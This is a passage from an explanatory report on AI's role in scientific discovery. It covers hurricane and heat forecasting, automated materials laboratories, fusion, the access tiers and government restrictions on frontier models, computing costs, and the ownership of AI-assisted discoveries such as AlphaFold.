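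AI models differ widely in how well they forecast hurricanes. In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and ECMWF both predicted storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. But ECMWF's model had essentially no skill at predicting storm strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Google DeepMind's model predicted both well. The center's forecasters used it alongside their traditional models and credited it with accurately predicting rapid changes in strength, as Freedman reported in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*.

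In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that its three-day cyclone forecasts were as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, a gain that normally takes about a decade. The company made this comparison itself. In an outside check of the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model was about as accurate on storm strength as the official forecast, and a method that combines several models was better than both (Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026)). Forecasters therefore still have good reason to use more than one model.

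### Record heat and other extremes

Extreme weather is a concern for AI forecasting because the past weather that models learn from includes no events far beyond existing records. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that three well-known AI models underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much, and that a physics-based model did better.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this weakness came from the type of forecast. Those AI models gave a single forecast, which they had learned to set at the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 44°C, the average is 40°C. When the local record is 42°C, a forecast of 40°C misses the 50% chance of a new record. Newer AI models produce an ensemble of dozens of possible forecasts, some of which can show 44°C.

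Tests of the newer models give much better results. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined record heat over land in 2022. Of these records, 39–45% were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction brought the physics-based ensemble down to 9–16%, but the AI still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

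Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles and found that they beat the physics-based ensemble on record heat and cold at almost every forecast range. For record winds, the advantage shrank with more extreme records and longer forecast ranges. Both studies tested the ensembles only on 2022, and neither covers heavy rain. Van Velthoven and colleagues also used grid squares of 1.5 degrees, or about 165 km at the equator, which are far too large to show a thunderstorm. AI now seems able to forecast record-breaking weather, but its skill at local floods and the most violent winds is less certain.

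A good target for 2030 is five-day AI forecasts that independent tests show to be as accurate as the best four-day forecasts of 2025, including for heat, wind and heavy rain. The chance of meeting it is perhaps 70%. Accurate forecasts of daily weather a month ahead are much less likely, because small errors in the starting conditions grow and usually make the forecast useless within about two weeks. Weather services already use AI models, so research improvements can reach public forecasts within months.

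### From a predicted crystal to a real one

To predict a new crystal, a computer calculates whether the crystal's atoms would have less energy in some other arrangement. If not, the crystal should be stable. But the calculation normally assumes a temperature of absolute zero, and it doesn't show how to make the crystal. It can also miss common materials. The Materials Project, a widely used database, lists 21 forms of silica as stable or nearly so, but not cristobalite, one of the most common real forms.

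Google DeepMind used its AI tool GNoME to speed up this search and proposed 2.2 million crystals. In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined some of them and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to the hundreds of crystals that others had made. Both sides could be right, because a crystal can exist without being useful or very different from a known one.

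A robotic laboratory in Berkeley, the A-Lab, tried to make predicted materials without human help. It mixed powders, baked them, and identified the product by X-ray diffraction, which measures how a crystal scatters X-rays. In November 2023 its creators reported that it had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days.

Critics led by Josh Leeman questioned the automated X-ray analysis. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that they also argued it had ignored disorder. A prediction may put two similar metals in separate, regular positions when the real crystal mixes them at random, so the supposedly new compound may be a known one. Another group, whose abstract appears on QxMD, noted that chemists had made one of the compounds in 2003 without fully working out its structure.

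Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later corrected their A-Lab paper. In *Author Correction*, they explain that "new" meant new to the A-Lab's prediction system, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the system's training data by mistake, then checked the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and judging four inconclusive. The corrected result is 36 out of 57, or 63%, which is still impressive for a robot working with unfamiliar recipes. It is weak evidence of discovery, though, because the paper no longer gives the number of those 36 that were new to science.

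### What automated laboratories have done since

Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, used AI to estimate which predicted crystals a laboratory could make. They drew the crystals from three databases, including GNoME's.

| Stage | Crystals left |
|---|---|
| Predicted by computer | 4.4 million |
| Very likely to be makeable, and free of platinum-group metals | about 15,000 |
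| Non-toxic oxides | about 500 |
| Probably new, and chemically realistic | 80 |
| Tried in the furnace | 24 |
| Could be measured afterwards | 16 |
| Matched the target | 7 |

Most of the narrowing was by choice, so the table doesn't show that the other 4.4 million crystals are impossible to make. The experiments took only three days, but eight samples stuck to their containers, and most of the successes were already known. The only completely new structure made up 3.3% of its sample. One of GNoME's crystals came out almost pure, but a 2023 paper had already reported making that compound.

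The A-Lab's creators have since built a version for materials that air would destroy. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to look for solids that conduct lithium well enough to replace the flammable liquid in batteries. AI agents running on GPT-5 chose the recipes, and the laboratory made and measured 352 samples. One of the agents' first 75 samples was both reasonably conductive and pure, compared with four of the last 75. This is weak evidence that the agents improved, because chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time. The conductivity threshold was also low, at 0.05 millisiemens per centimetre, when battery designers usually want at least 1.

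Baking was the slowest step, at 21 hours on average. Baking 352 samples in two furnaces that hold six each takes at least 26 days, however quickly the AI chooses the recipes. Some other materials are much quicker to make. One automated laboratory found brighter lead-free light-emitting crystals in 12 hours, according to StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* (2026).

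The most useful result may be the dataset in *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026). The A-Lab combined 46 common ingredients in every possible pair, which gave 1,035 reactions. Human experts checked the identification of every product, which addresses a main criticism of the 2023 paper. The dataset also includes failed reactions, so an AI can learn which recipes to avoid.

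The A-Lab now runs rounds of experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* But if a rack jams at night, the work stops and a graduate student gets an email. Google DeepMind (2025) planned to open a laboratory in the UK in 2026 that would make and measure hundreds of materials a day. At 300 a day, testing all of GNoME's predictions would take 20 years, so the choice of which materials to test still matters a lot.

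General-purpose models can also propose materials, but they have trouble working out how to make them. *Material Discovery Bench*, from the company Discovered Materials, tested seven models on finding heat-conducting insulators for computer chips. All seven found new materials that looked stable in calculations, and the best model averaged four per attempt. Only one material from any of the models had a plausible way to be made.

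### Why a material takes years to become a product

A new battery material usually begins as a gram or so of powder. Several slow steps follow:

- **Make it in bulk.** Small details of a recipe matter. When the A-Lab made sodium conductors, it added 10% extra sodium carbonate because some sodium escapes in the heat, according to *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (2026). A factory furnace heats tonnes of powder less evenly, so engineers have to work out such details again.
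- **Make it work with other parts.** A material that conducts lithium well is useless if it reacts with the electrodes or cracks as they swell.
- **Find out how long it lasts.** If one charge and discharge takes six hours, 1,000 of them take 250 days. If the battery then fails, the next version needs another 250 days.
- **Build a factory and convince customers.** A carmaker won't put a new battery in a million cars until it has tested cells from the real production line.

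In 1980, scientists reported the cathode material later used in the first commercial lithium-ion batteries, which Sony began selling in 1991. Suppose AI finds a better material in January 2027. If basic measurements take six months, battery tests 18 months, a pilot production line two years, and a factory and customer approval another two years, batteries made with it would go on sale in January 2033. If AI also halved the time for measurements and battery tests, they would go on sale in January 2032.

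AI can shorten some battery testing. In 2019 researchers at Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute trained a model to predict how many charges a battery would last, using data from its first 100, with an average error of about 9%. Such predictions let engineers drop bad designs early. They are less reliable for new materials, which may fail in ways that the training data don't include.

By 2030, automated laboratories will probably have made thousands of compounds that are new to science, and some should beat existing materials in laboratory tests. A material should count towards this forecast only if an independent laboratory has made it, confirmed its structure and measured the useful property. Mass-market products based on a completely new AI-discovered material are unlikely by 2030. AI could help sooner where a factory can add a new ingredient to an existing process, such as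 a different additive in a battery's liquid electrolyte.

Solar cells have a similar problem. The most promising new type puts a layer of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals, on top of ordinary silicon. In 2025 the Chinese company LONGi reported that a small cell of this type turned 34.85% of sunlight into electricity, above the limit of about 29% for silicon alone. The main weakness of perovskites is durability, and AI can search for ones that last longer. But buyers expect a panel to work for 25 years or more, and tests with extra heat and moisture only partly replace years outdoors. Ordinary silicon panels also keep getting cheaper, mostly through mass production, so new cells have to compete with a falling price.

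### What AI can do for fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the sun. Most large projects use a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine in which magnets hold a plasma, a gas of charged particles, at more than 100 million degrees.

AI's clearest progress in fusion has been in controlling the plasma, which can become unstable within milliseconds. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an AI in a simulator and then let it control all 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak, where it held the plasma in several shapes. In 2024 a team led by Princeton researchers used AI on a US tokamak to predict one type of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjust the machine to avoid it. These experiments last seconds, and researchers can run many in a day, so AI can learn quickly once a machine exists.

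AI also helps with simulation and design. A specialised model trained to imitate a slow physics simulation can give an approximate answer in a fraction of a second. Engineers can then compare thousands of magnet shapes instead of dozens and run the full simulation only on the best. Google DeepMind's 2025 partnership with the UK government covers fusion as well as new materials, according to Fortune (2025).

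None of this replaces the physical work of building fusion plants and manufacturing their magnets. The plants also need parts that can survive years of neutron bombardment, and no existing fusion machine produces that much steady bombardment. If a wall panel has to last five years, a test at double the intensity still takes two and a half years. Most designs must also make their own tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and nobody has yet demonstrated a complete system for this. Licensing takes time too, although the US regulator decided in 2023 to treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than like ordinary nuclear reactors.

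The dates below are the ones the builders gave in 2024 and 2025. Fusion projects often run late.

| Machine | Builder | Planned date | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC, Massachusetts | Commonwealth Fusion Systems | 2027 | First plasma, then more energy from fusion than goes into heating the plasma |
| BEST, China | Chinese Academy of Sciences and partners | 2027 | Construction finished |
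| Orion, Washington state | Helion | 2028 | Electricity for Microsoft |
| ARC, Virginia | Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Early 2030s | Electricity for the grid |
| ITER, France | 33 countries | 2034; 2039 with full fusion fuel | Research, with no electricity |
| STEP, England | UK government | About 2040 | Electricity for the grid |

A forecast of "net energy" needs to specify which energy inputs it counts. In December 2022 a US laboratory fired lasers carrying 2.05 megajoules at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules from fusion. That was a scientific success, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. SPARC could similarly produce more energy than its plasma absorbs and still use more electricity than its fusion output could generate.

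By 2030, AI will very probably be controlling plasmas in several fusion machines, and SPARC has a good chance of reaching its energy goal. A fusion plant is unlikely by then to be sending more electricity to the grid than it uses, month after month. Only Helion has promised anything close to this before 2030, and it uses a different, unproven design.

### Forecasts that need a finished product

LEAP's moderate scenario for 2030 includes rapid but not revolutionary advances in solar cells and parts for fusion reactors. People with all the facts could still reasonably disagree about whether this had happened. Some might count a record set by a one-square-centimetre solar cell, while others might count only a panel that people can buy. "Better energy storage" would be just as vague. The table therefore gives two forecasts for each idea, one about a laboratory result and one about a product.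 The probabilities are rough judgements.

| Field | Laboratory result by the end of 2030 | Chance | Finished product by the end of 2030 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cells | Independent tests show that a perovskite found with AI lasts longer than the best of 2025 | 85% | A company sells a gigawatt of panels a year that use it | 10% |
| Energy storage | A solid battery material found with AI survives 1,000 charges in a complete cell | 80% | A mass-market car uses it | 5% |
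| Fusion | A part designed with AI improves results in a working machine | 95% | A plant supplies more electricity than it uses for a month | 3% |

Major AI advances in energy by 2030 could be almost certain in the laboratory but extremely unlikely in products. Epoch AI similarly expects the physical parts of research to have advanced less than the digital parts by then, which it says will give people strong reasons to spend money to remove the physical bottlenecks. A company with ten excellent battery materials and only one pilot line, for example, has a good reason to build more lines, although the resulting batteries would mostly reach customers after 2030.

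## Who can use the AI systems that make discoveries

A researcher who wants to make a discovery with AI needs a good enough model, permission to use it for that work, enough money to run it for as long as necessary, and a way to test what it proposes. Different people control these things, and a scientist who lacks any one of them may be unable to turn a promising idea into a discovery.

| What a researcher needs | Who controls it | Example from 2026 |
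|---|---|---|
| The strongest models | AI companies, with growing influence from governments | An internal Claude model produced the November papers on lattice cryptography |
| Permission for sensitive work | AI companies and governments | In August Anthropic's best public model still blocked questions about drug development |
| Computing power | Data centre owners and research funders | Designing proteins for one target used up to $10,000 of rented chips |
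| Laboratories, patients and data | Universities, hospitals and companies | An AI can propose a drug, but only a hospital can find patients to try it |

### Models that only their makers can use

AI companies' staff can use new models for research while the companies test them before release. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) gives some idea of how much this early access matters. Many of the free specialised models for designing proteins run slowly. Claude Mythos 5.1, which selected outside organisations can use, made seven of them up to 2.5 times as fast. An internal model then made more than 30 of them about four times as fast on average, in just under four weeks. This isn't a controlled comparison, and Anthropic may have put more effort into the later project.

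Anthropic published the faster code, so protein designers everywhere can benefit from the model without having access to it, but Anthropic chose the task. OpenAI similarly chose the roughly 4,000 open problems it gave a model before its October release, and mathematicians elsewhere had no way to add their own.

Governments also influence which models are released. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but names none of the models. If he is right, scientists can't object to these decisions, which affect their work, because they don't know about them.

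### One model with two levels of access

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations that secure important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to general users, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, remained restricted to selected users.

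Three days later the US government used its export powers to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. As written, the order covered a Canadian scientist working in Boston as well as a laboratory in Toronto. By 27 June the government had agreed to let more than 100 companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The government has since lifted the export controls, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest version as available to vetted organisations.

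Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the September versions are the same model with different safeguards. The names can give the mistaken impression that Mythos is smarter. Because the safeguards mainly concern cybersecurity and biology, a mathematician probably loses little by using Fable, while a virologist may find it useless for the main part of her work.

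Security professionals can now apply for access through a regular process. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, depending on the work a team does. OpenAI took a similar approach with its Astra model. It planned a broad release but at first limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

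### Will governments block a release?

Shortly before the June order, the LEAP panel forecast whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

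Forecasters who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos as a sign that models had become dangerous enough to restrict. They also pointed to new powers under the EU's AI Act taking effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction argued that governments have less need to act if companies restrain themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

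The survey closed on 10 June, two days before the US order. The order didn't count toward the forecast because Anthropic had already released both models, but it showed that the US government was willing to cut off access to a leading model within days. That makes the forecast of 50% by 2030 look too low. VandeHei's report also suggests that it is too low, although a secret refusal might never be counted, because the institute would need evidence that it happened.

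### Who qualifies for biology

Safe and dangerous requests are harder to separate in biology than in most subjects. For example, a drug company and a poisoner both need to know whether a molecule is poisonous. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic changed Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests. The company wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, but it still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

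That change did little for professional biologists. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists*, published later that month, told researchers in biology and chemistry that they would have to keep using the company's less capable Opus models. Fable would still block professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants.

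OpenAI has a comparable programme. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and their research must fit their institution's mission. OpenAI also describes a special access programme for select institutions that already have service agreements with it, and it considers their biosafety and security controls. These requirements are sensible ways to distinguish legitimate researchers from terrorists, but they favour large institutions with a biosafety officer and a legal department. A capable scientist at a small college may have neither.

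Scientists in most poorer countries can apply for Anthropic's free credits, which pay for use of its models. The official rules exclude residents of nine named countries, including Myanmar, Sudan and Syria, and of three Russian-occupied regions of Ukraine. A laboratory in Kenya or Bangladesh can apply on the same terms as one in California. Every application goes through a biosecurity check. The credits cover only public models, so a Kenyan biologist who wins them still has to qualify separately for Mythos.

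The company also offered 10,000 scientists a year's subscription, either free or for $15 a month with higher limits. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) restricts the offer to accredited universities and nonprofit research institutes in regions where the plan is available. Each laboratory can have up to 25 seats, so 400 large laboratories could take all of them. UNESCO counted nearly 9 million researchers worldwide in 2018, about 900 for every seat. Anthropic intends to add more seats. Its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) reports support for hundreds of projects and partnerships with 20 institutions worldwide. None of the rules reserves a share for poorer countries, where scientists are more likely to struggle to pay once the free year ends.

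### The dispute over cryptography

The companies and the US government have also restricted some of the discoveries themselves. According to VandeHei, talks began in the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results.

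On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to new forms of encryption. The New York Times then reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The NSA disputed such reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because an agency could ask for a pause in one line of research without trying to slow AI in general.

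Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the findings and said they would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but did not announce a pause.

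A day earlier, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had argued for care in publishing dangerous results but against slowing the research that finds them. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that cryptography is strong because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

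The joint statement supports her second argument. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could probably do the same, in China or elsewhere. If the American companies stopped looking, they would be less likely to learn what an attacker might already know.

There is a good case for keeping the methods secret for now, because nobody can take back a published attack and organisations need time to replace their encryption. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what they found, do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. A hospital or a small bank will probably take longer.

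Secrecy also prevents outside cryptographers from checking whether the weaknesses are as limited as the companies say, and from studying them to design better systems. The NSA has mixed interests, since it protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, and the companies want to keep developing their models.

Anthropic handled its separate findings on lattice cryptography in a way that addressed most of these concerns. According to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When* (2026), the company privately showed the findings to several cryptographers in November. It then published them, and the independent panel released its assessment. Rumours spread in the days before publication, which Knodel blames more on impatient commentators than on the process.

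Outside experts should examine the secret findings now, and these findings should also be published once most important systems have changed. The joint statement gives no date for publication, so a reasonable delay could become permanent secrecy, particularly if the government has the final say.

Cryptography is also an unusually easy case, because replacements for the weak systems already exist. A dangerous discovery about a virus might have no remedy for many years, so the argument for withholding it would be much stronger and a fixed publication date would make less sense.

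### What a research grant would buy

Even a researcher with full access has to pay for computing, and companies own most of the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in large AI systems rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. About 75% of the total was in the United States and 15% in China. The data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the sample would have to be very unrepresentative for universities to own most of that capacity.

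The attack on the HAWK signature scheme that Anthropic reported in July cost about $100,000 in computing. A common type of grant from the US National Institutes of Health pays a laboratory up to $250,000 a year for up to five years, or $1.25 million in total, before the university's overheads. Laboratories normally spend most of that on salaries and supplies. The table assumes that each $100,000 attempt at a discovery has an independent 10% chance of success.

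| Who pays | Money for AI | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory that spends a tenth of its grant | $125,000 | 1 | 10% |
| A laboratory that spends the whole grant | $1.25 million | 12 | 72% |
| A company | $10 million | 100 | Over 99.9% |

The laboratory in the second row could not pay any staff. The company's advantage is larger than its budget alone would give it, because it can expect about ten successes and does not have to worry about any single failure. A laboratory with only one attempt will probably choose a safer problem or not make an attempt at all.

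Falling prices widen access only slowly. Anthropic estimates that Fable 5.1 costs 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. If the price of an attempt also fell by 25%, from $100,000 to $75,000, a tenth of the grant would still buy only one attempt. Anthropic's free credits of up to $50,000 per project would cover half an attempt at the original price.

But many discoveries are much cheaper. At $500 per attempt on a lesser-known mathematical problem and one result per 11 attempts, $125,000 would buy 250 attempts and produce about 23 results. University mathematicians can therefore afford to compete on many modest problems, but not to run anything like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project.

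Protein design falls in between. In its test of Claude on this task, Anthropic allowed up to $10,000 of computing per target, or about 2,500 hours on one high-end chip. The company acknowledges that most protein designers couldn't afford this. A laboratory with a single server of eight such chips would have needed 13 days of exclusive use per target. If the newer code makes the whole process four times as fast, the cost falls to about $2,500 and the time to a little over three days. Credits for Claude wouldn't pay for the chips, because Anthropic rented those from another company.

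The Aspen Institute's *Building the Future of Science* (2026), based on discussions with 47 participants from seven countries, describes how universities must divide limited AI resources among researchers and fields. A committee that can fund ten projects out of fifty will tend to choose those most likely to work, which leaves the riskier searches to companies.

### From a good model to a finished discovery

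A university biologist with access to Mythos and enough computing power to use it might have 300 promising protein designs within a week but no money to make the proteins. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect this to become normal as new ideas get easier to produce (*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, 2026).

The gap is largest for medicines. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing one new drug to market, which includes the cost of failed drugs and of tying up money for years. The same amount would pay for 26,000 attempts at $100,000 each. Even a university with unlimited free AI would need a company or a government to pay for large trials.

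Some resources needed to test discoveries are scarce even for those with money. Clinical trials need volunteers, and suitable volunteers will be harder to find as treatments target ever smaller groups of patients. Testing a theory in particle physics may require time on a machine like the Large Hadron Collider, and researchers already compete for that time.

Access to data can be an equally serious obstacle. Hospitals hold the records that an AI would need to look for new uses of old drugs, and privacy rules limit who can see them. Drug companies hold unpublished results from their own failed projects. Tomašev and colleagues add that past records show which things occur together but usually not which one causes the other, so even a scientist with excellent data would still need an experiment. Public data can help a great deal, though. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures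 that scientists had been depositing in a free database since the 1970s.

AI companies have started to acquire their own laboratories. Anthropic opened one for biology in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*). A company with an unreleased model, a large supply of chips and a laboratory can go from a question to a tested molecule without asking anyone else for access.

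Shared laboratories offer outsiders some of the same advantages. Carnegie Mellon University has built a $40 million "cloud lab", where automated equipment runs experiments that researchers submit over the internet. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation offered up to $100 million for a network of similar laboratories. Anthropic and the company Adaptyv Bio are running a protein design competition that will pay for laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs. For a small team, the tests may well be worth more than the competition's $1 million in Claude credits, because the team could design proteins with one of several free models but would still need a laboratory to make them.

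### What public programmes and open models add

Several governments provide computing power to researchers who couldn't otherwise afford it. The table shows the situation in 2025, the latest year with comparable figures.

| Programme | Size | Who can use it | Delivered by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot, US | Computing from federal agencies and donated by companies | Researchers and teachers at US institutions | Support for more than 400 research teams |
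| Genesis Mission, US | 17 national laboratories; over $320 million in first investments | The laboratories and approved partners | Agreements with 24 organisations |
| AI Research Resource, UK | Isambard-AI, with 5,448 high-end chips, and a smaller machine | UK researchers and smaller companies | Both machines in use |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 chips | Indian researchers, students and start-ups | Chips at under $1 an hour on average |

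These programmes are large enough to matter. Isambard-AI, if used for nothing else, could handle about 52 protein targets a day, even at the original 2,500 chip-hours each. At India's prices, one target would cost less than $2,500, although the chips differ in speed. However, the figures count users and machines, and a programme can give hundreds of teams a little computing without giving any of them enough for a difficult discovery.

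The US pilot is the clearest example of this problem. In 2023, an official task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the full version, but the pilot has had to rely on existing machines and donations.

President Trump launched the **Genesis Mission** in November 2025 to connect the Department of Energy's supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories so that AI agents can use them all. Few universities could assemble that combination, which addresses the shortages of both testing and chips. The department wants to double the productivity of American research within ten years, but it is too early to tell whether it will succeed. The mission will most help scientists at the national laboratories and their partners. Security checks will probably keep many foreign researchers out, and a chemist at a small US college will need a partner inside the mission.

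AI companies rarely let outsiders copy their best models, so a national supercomputer usually can't run Claude or GPT. It can run specialised scientific models and open-weight models. Public computing power and open-weight models are therefore much more useful together than separately.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed models on average. The best open-weight models now come from China and are still only months behind the best released closed models. They are further behind unreleased models, but nobody outside the companies can measure by how much. A lag of a few months hardly matters to a chemist who wants help with data analysis, but it matters a great deal to a mathematician racing a company to prove the same theorem.

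The largest open-weight models need a server with about eight high-end chips. But no company can switch these models off, and an order like the one of 12 June can't remove the copies that people already have. For a laboratory in a country that might lose access to American models, that security may be worth a few months' delay.

Open-weight models also worry people who want to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. If these models stay only months behind the leading closed models, holding back a model like Mythos delays the spread of its abilities by only months. That can be enough time to fix a list of software flaws, but it isn't enough to prepare the world for a new biological threat. Restrictions on biological abilities will therefore work for long only if the developers of open-weight models hold back the same abilities.

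## Who owns the discoveries and what they cost

Whoever makes a discovery can publish it, patent it or keep it secret. That choice determines who may use the result, and it affects the price of a medicine more than the cost of discovering it does.

### Publishing, patenting and secrecy

Publication lets anyone read a result and build on it. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for 20 years from the application. In return, the owner must describe the invention well enough for other experts to reproduce it. A secret can last forever, but it gives no protection against a competitor who works out the same thing independently.

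Theorems spread freely because patent law doesn't cover pure mathematics, copying a proof costs almost nothing, and nobody needs a regulator's approval to use one. A pill is often cheap to copy too, but its developer has to pay for trials before selling it. If competitors could sell the same pill as soon as it was approved, they could easily undercut the developer because they would have no trial costs to recover. Patents prevent this for a limited time, and patients or their insurers pay a higher price until the patents expire.

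Secrecy works badly for a pill, because a chemist can buy one and analyse it. It works much better for an AI model's parameters or the process a factory uses to grow an antibody. A company can publish some of its research, keep its best model secret and patent the drugs that the model helps to design.

Publishing potential medicines can also discourage companies from developing them. If an AI company posted a million promising molecules online, other companies would find it hard to patent them, because a patent requires something new. Anyone could use the molecules, but drug companies would have less reason to pay for trials. Drug regulation partly solves this problem by delaying copies of new drugs, even those without a patent. In the United States, a new chemical drug gets at least five years without generic copies after approval, and a biological drug such as an antibody gets 12.

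### What happened to AlphaFold

AlphaFold became less open as it became more useful for designing drugs.

| System | Code | Trained parameters | Can a drug company use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Free for any use | Free for any use since 2022 | Yes |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Now free for any use | Non-commercial use only | No |
| Isomorphic Labs' own system (2026) | Secret | Secret | Only as a partner |
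| Boltz-2, an open alternative (2025) | Free for any use | Free for any use | Yes |

A drug company can download AlphaFold 2 and run it on a confidential project without telling Google. AlphaFold 3 predicts not only the shapes of proteins but also how they fit together with DNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. When Google DeepMind announced it in May 2024, scientists could use it only through a website that did not let them test potential drugs. According to Human Progress' *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, the company said this restricted access balanced open research with its commercial interests. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs was already using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. Scientists objected that they couldn't reproduce the published results, and Google DeepMind released the code and parameters six months after the announcement.

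The current licence for AlphaFold 3's code (Google DeepMind, 2024) allows commercial use, but the code is of little use without the parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training. The parameters have separate terms. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) quotes them as permitting only "non-commercial use by, or on behalf of, non-commercial organizations". The same limit applies to the model's predictions. A university biologist can therefore publish a paper based on AlphaFold 3, but a two-person start-up working on a rare disease can't use the model. EMBL-EBI, the European institute that hosts AlphaFold's public database, says the AlphaFold 3 website is also for non-commercial use only.

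Google has kept a similar approach for AlphaGenome, a later model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. Under the *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, Google provides the parameters to organisations "at its sole discretion". The terms also cover any model trained to imitate AlphaGenome.

Isomorphic Labs hasn't released its drug design system, which it says is much more accurate than AlphaFold 3. Drug companies can benefit from it by partnering with the company. In 2024, Eli Lilly and Novartis paid Isomorphic a combined $82.5 million upfront and promised up to $2.9 billion more if their projects reached certain goals, plus royalties on sales.

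Other developers took only four to six months to produce open models about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. In September 2024 the start-up Chai Discovery reported that its model, Chai-1, correctly placed 77% of drug-like molecules in a standard test, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. Boltz-1, from MIT, followed in November. Its successor, Boltz-2, also estimates how tightly a molecule attaches to a protein. Its makers reported that it was nearly as accurate as physics calculations and about 1,000 times as fast. The company behind the Boltz models raised $110 million in 2026, according to Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, so it can probably afford to keep improving them.

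All these models, including AlphaFold 3, do much worse on molecules unlike those in their training data. Isomorphic reported its largest gains on these unfamiliar molecules, which are also the most likely source of a new drug. Open models are therefore good enough for a lot of ordinary work but probably well behind the best private system on unfamiliar targets, though outsiders can't measure the gap. The restrictions on AlphaFold 3 protected Google's lead only briefly, partly because the company had published a paper explaining the method. A company that publishes only its test scores can expect to keep its lead for longer.

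### Who counts as the inventor

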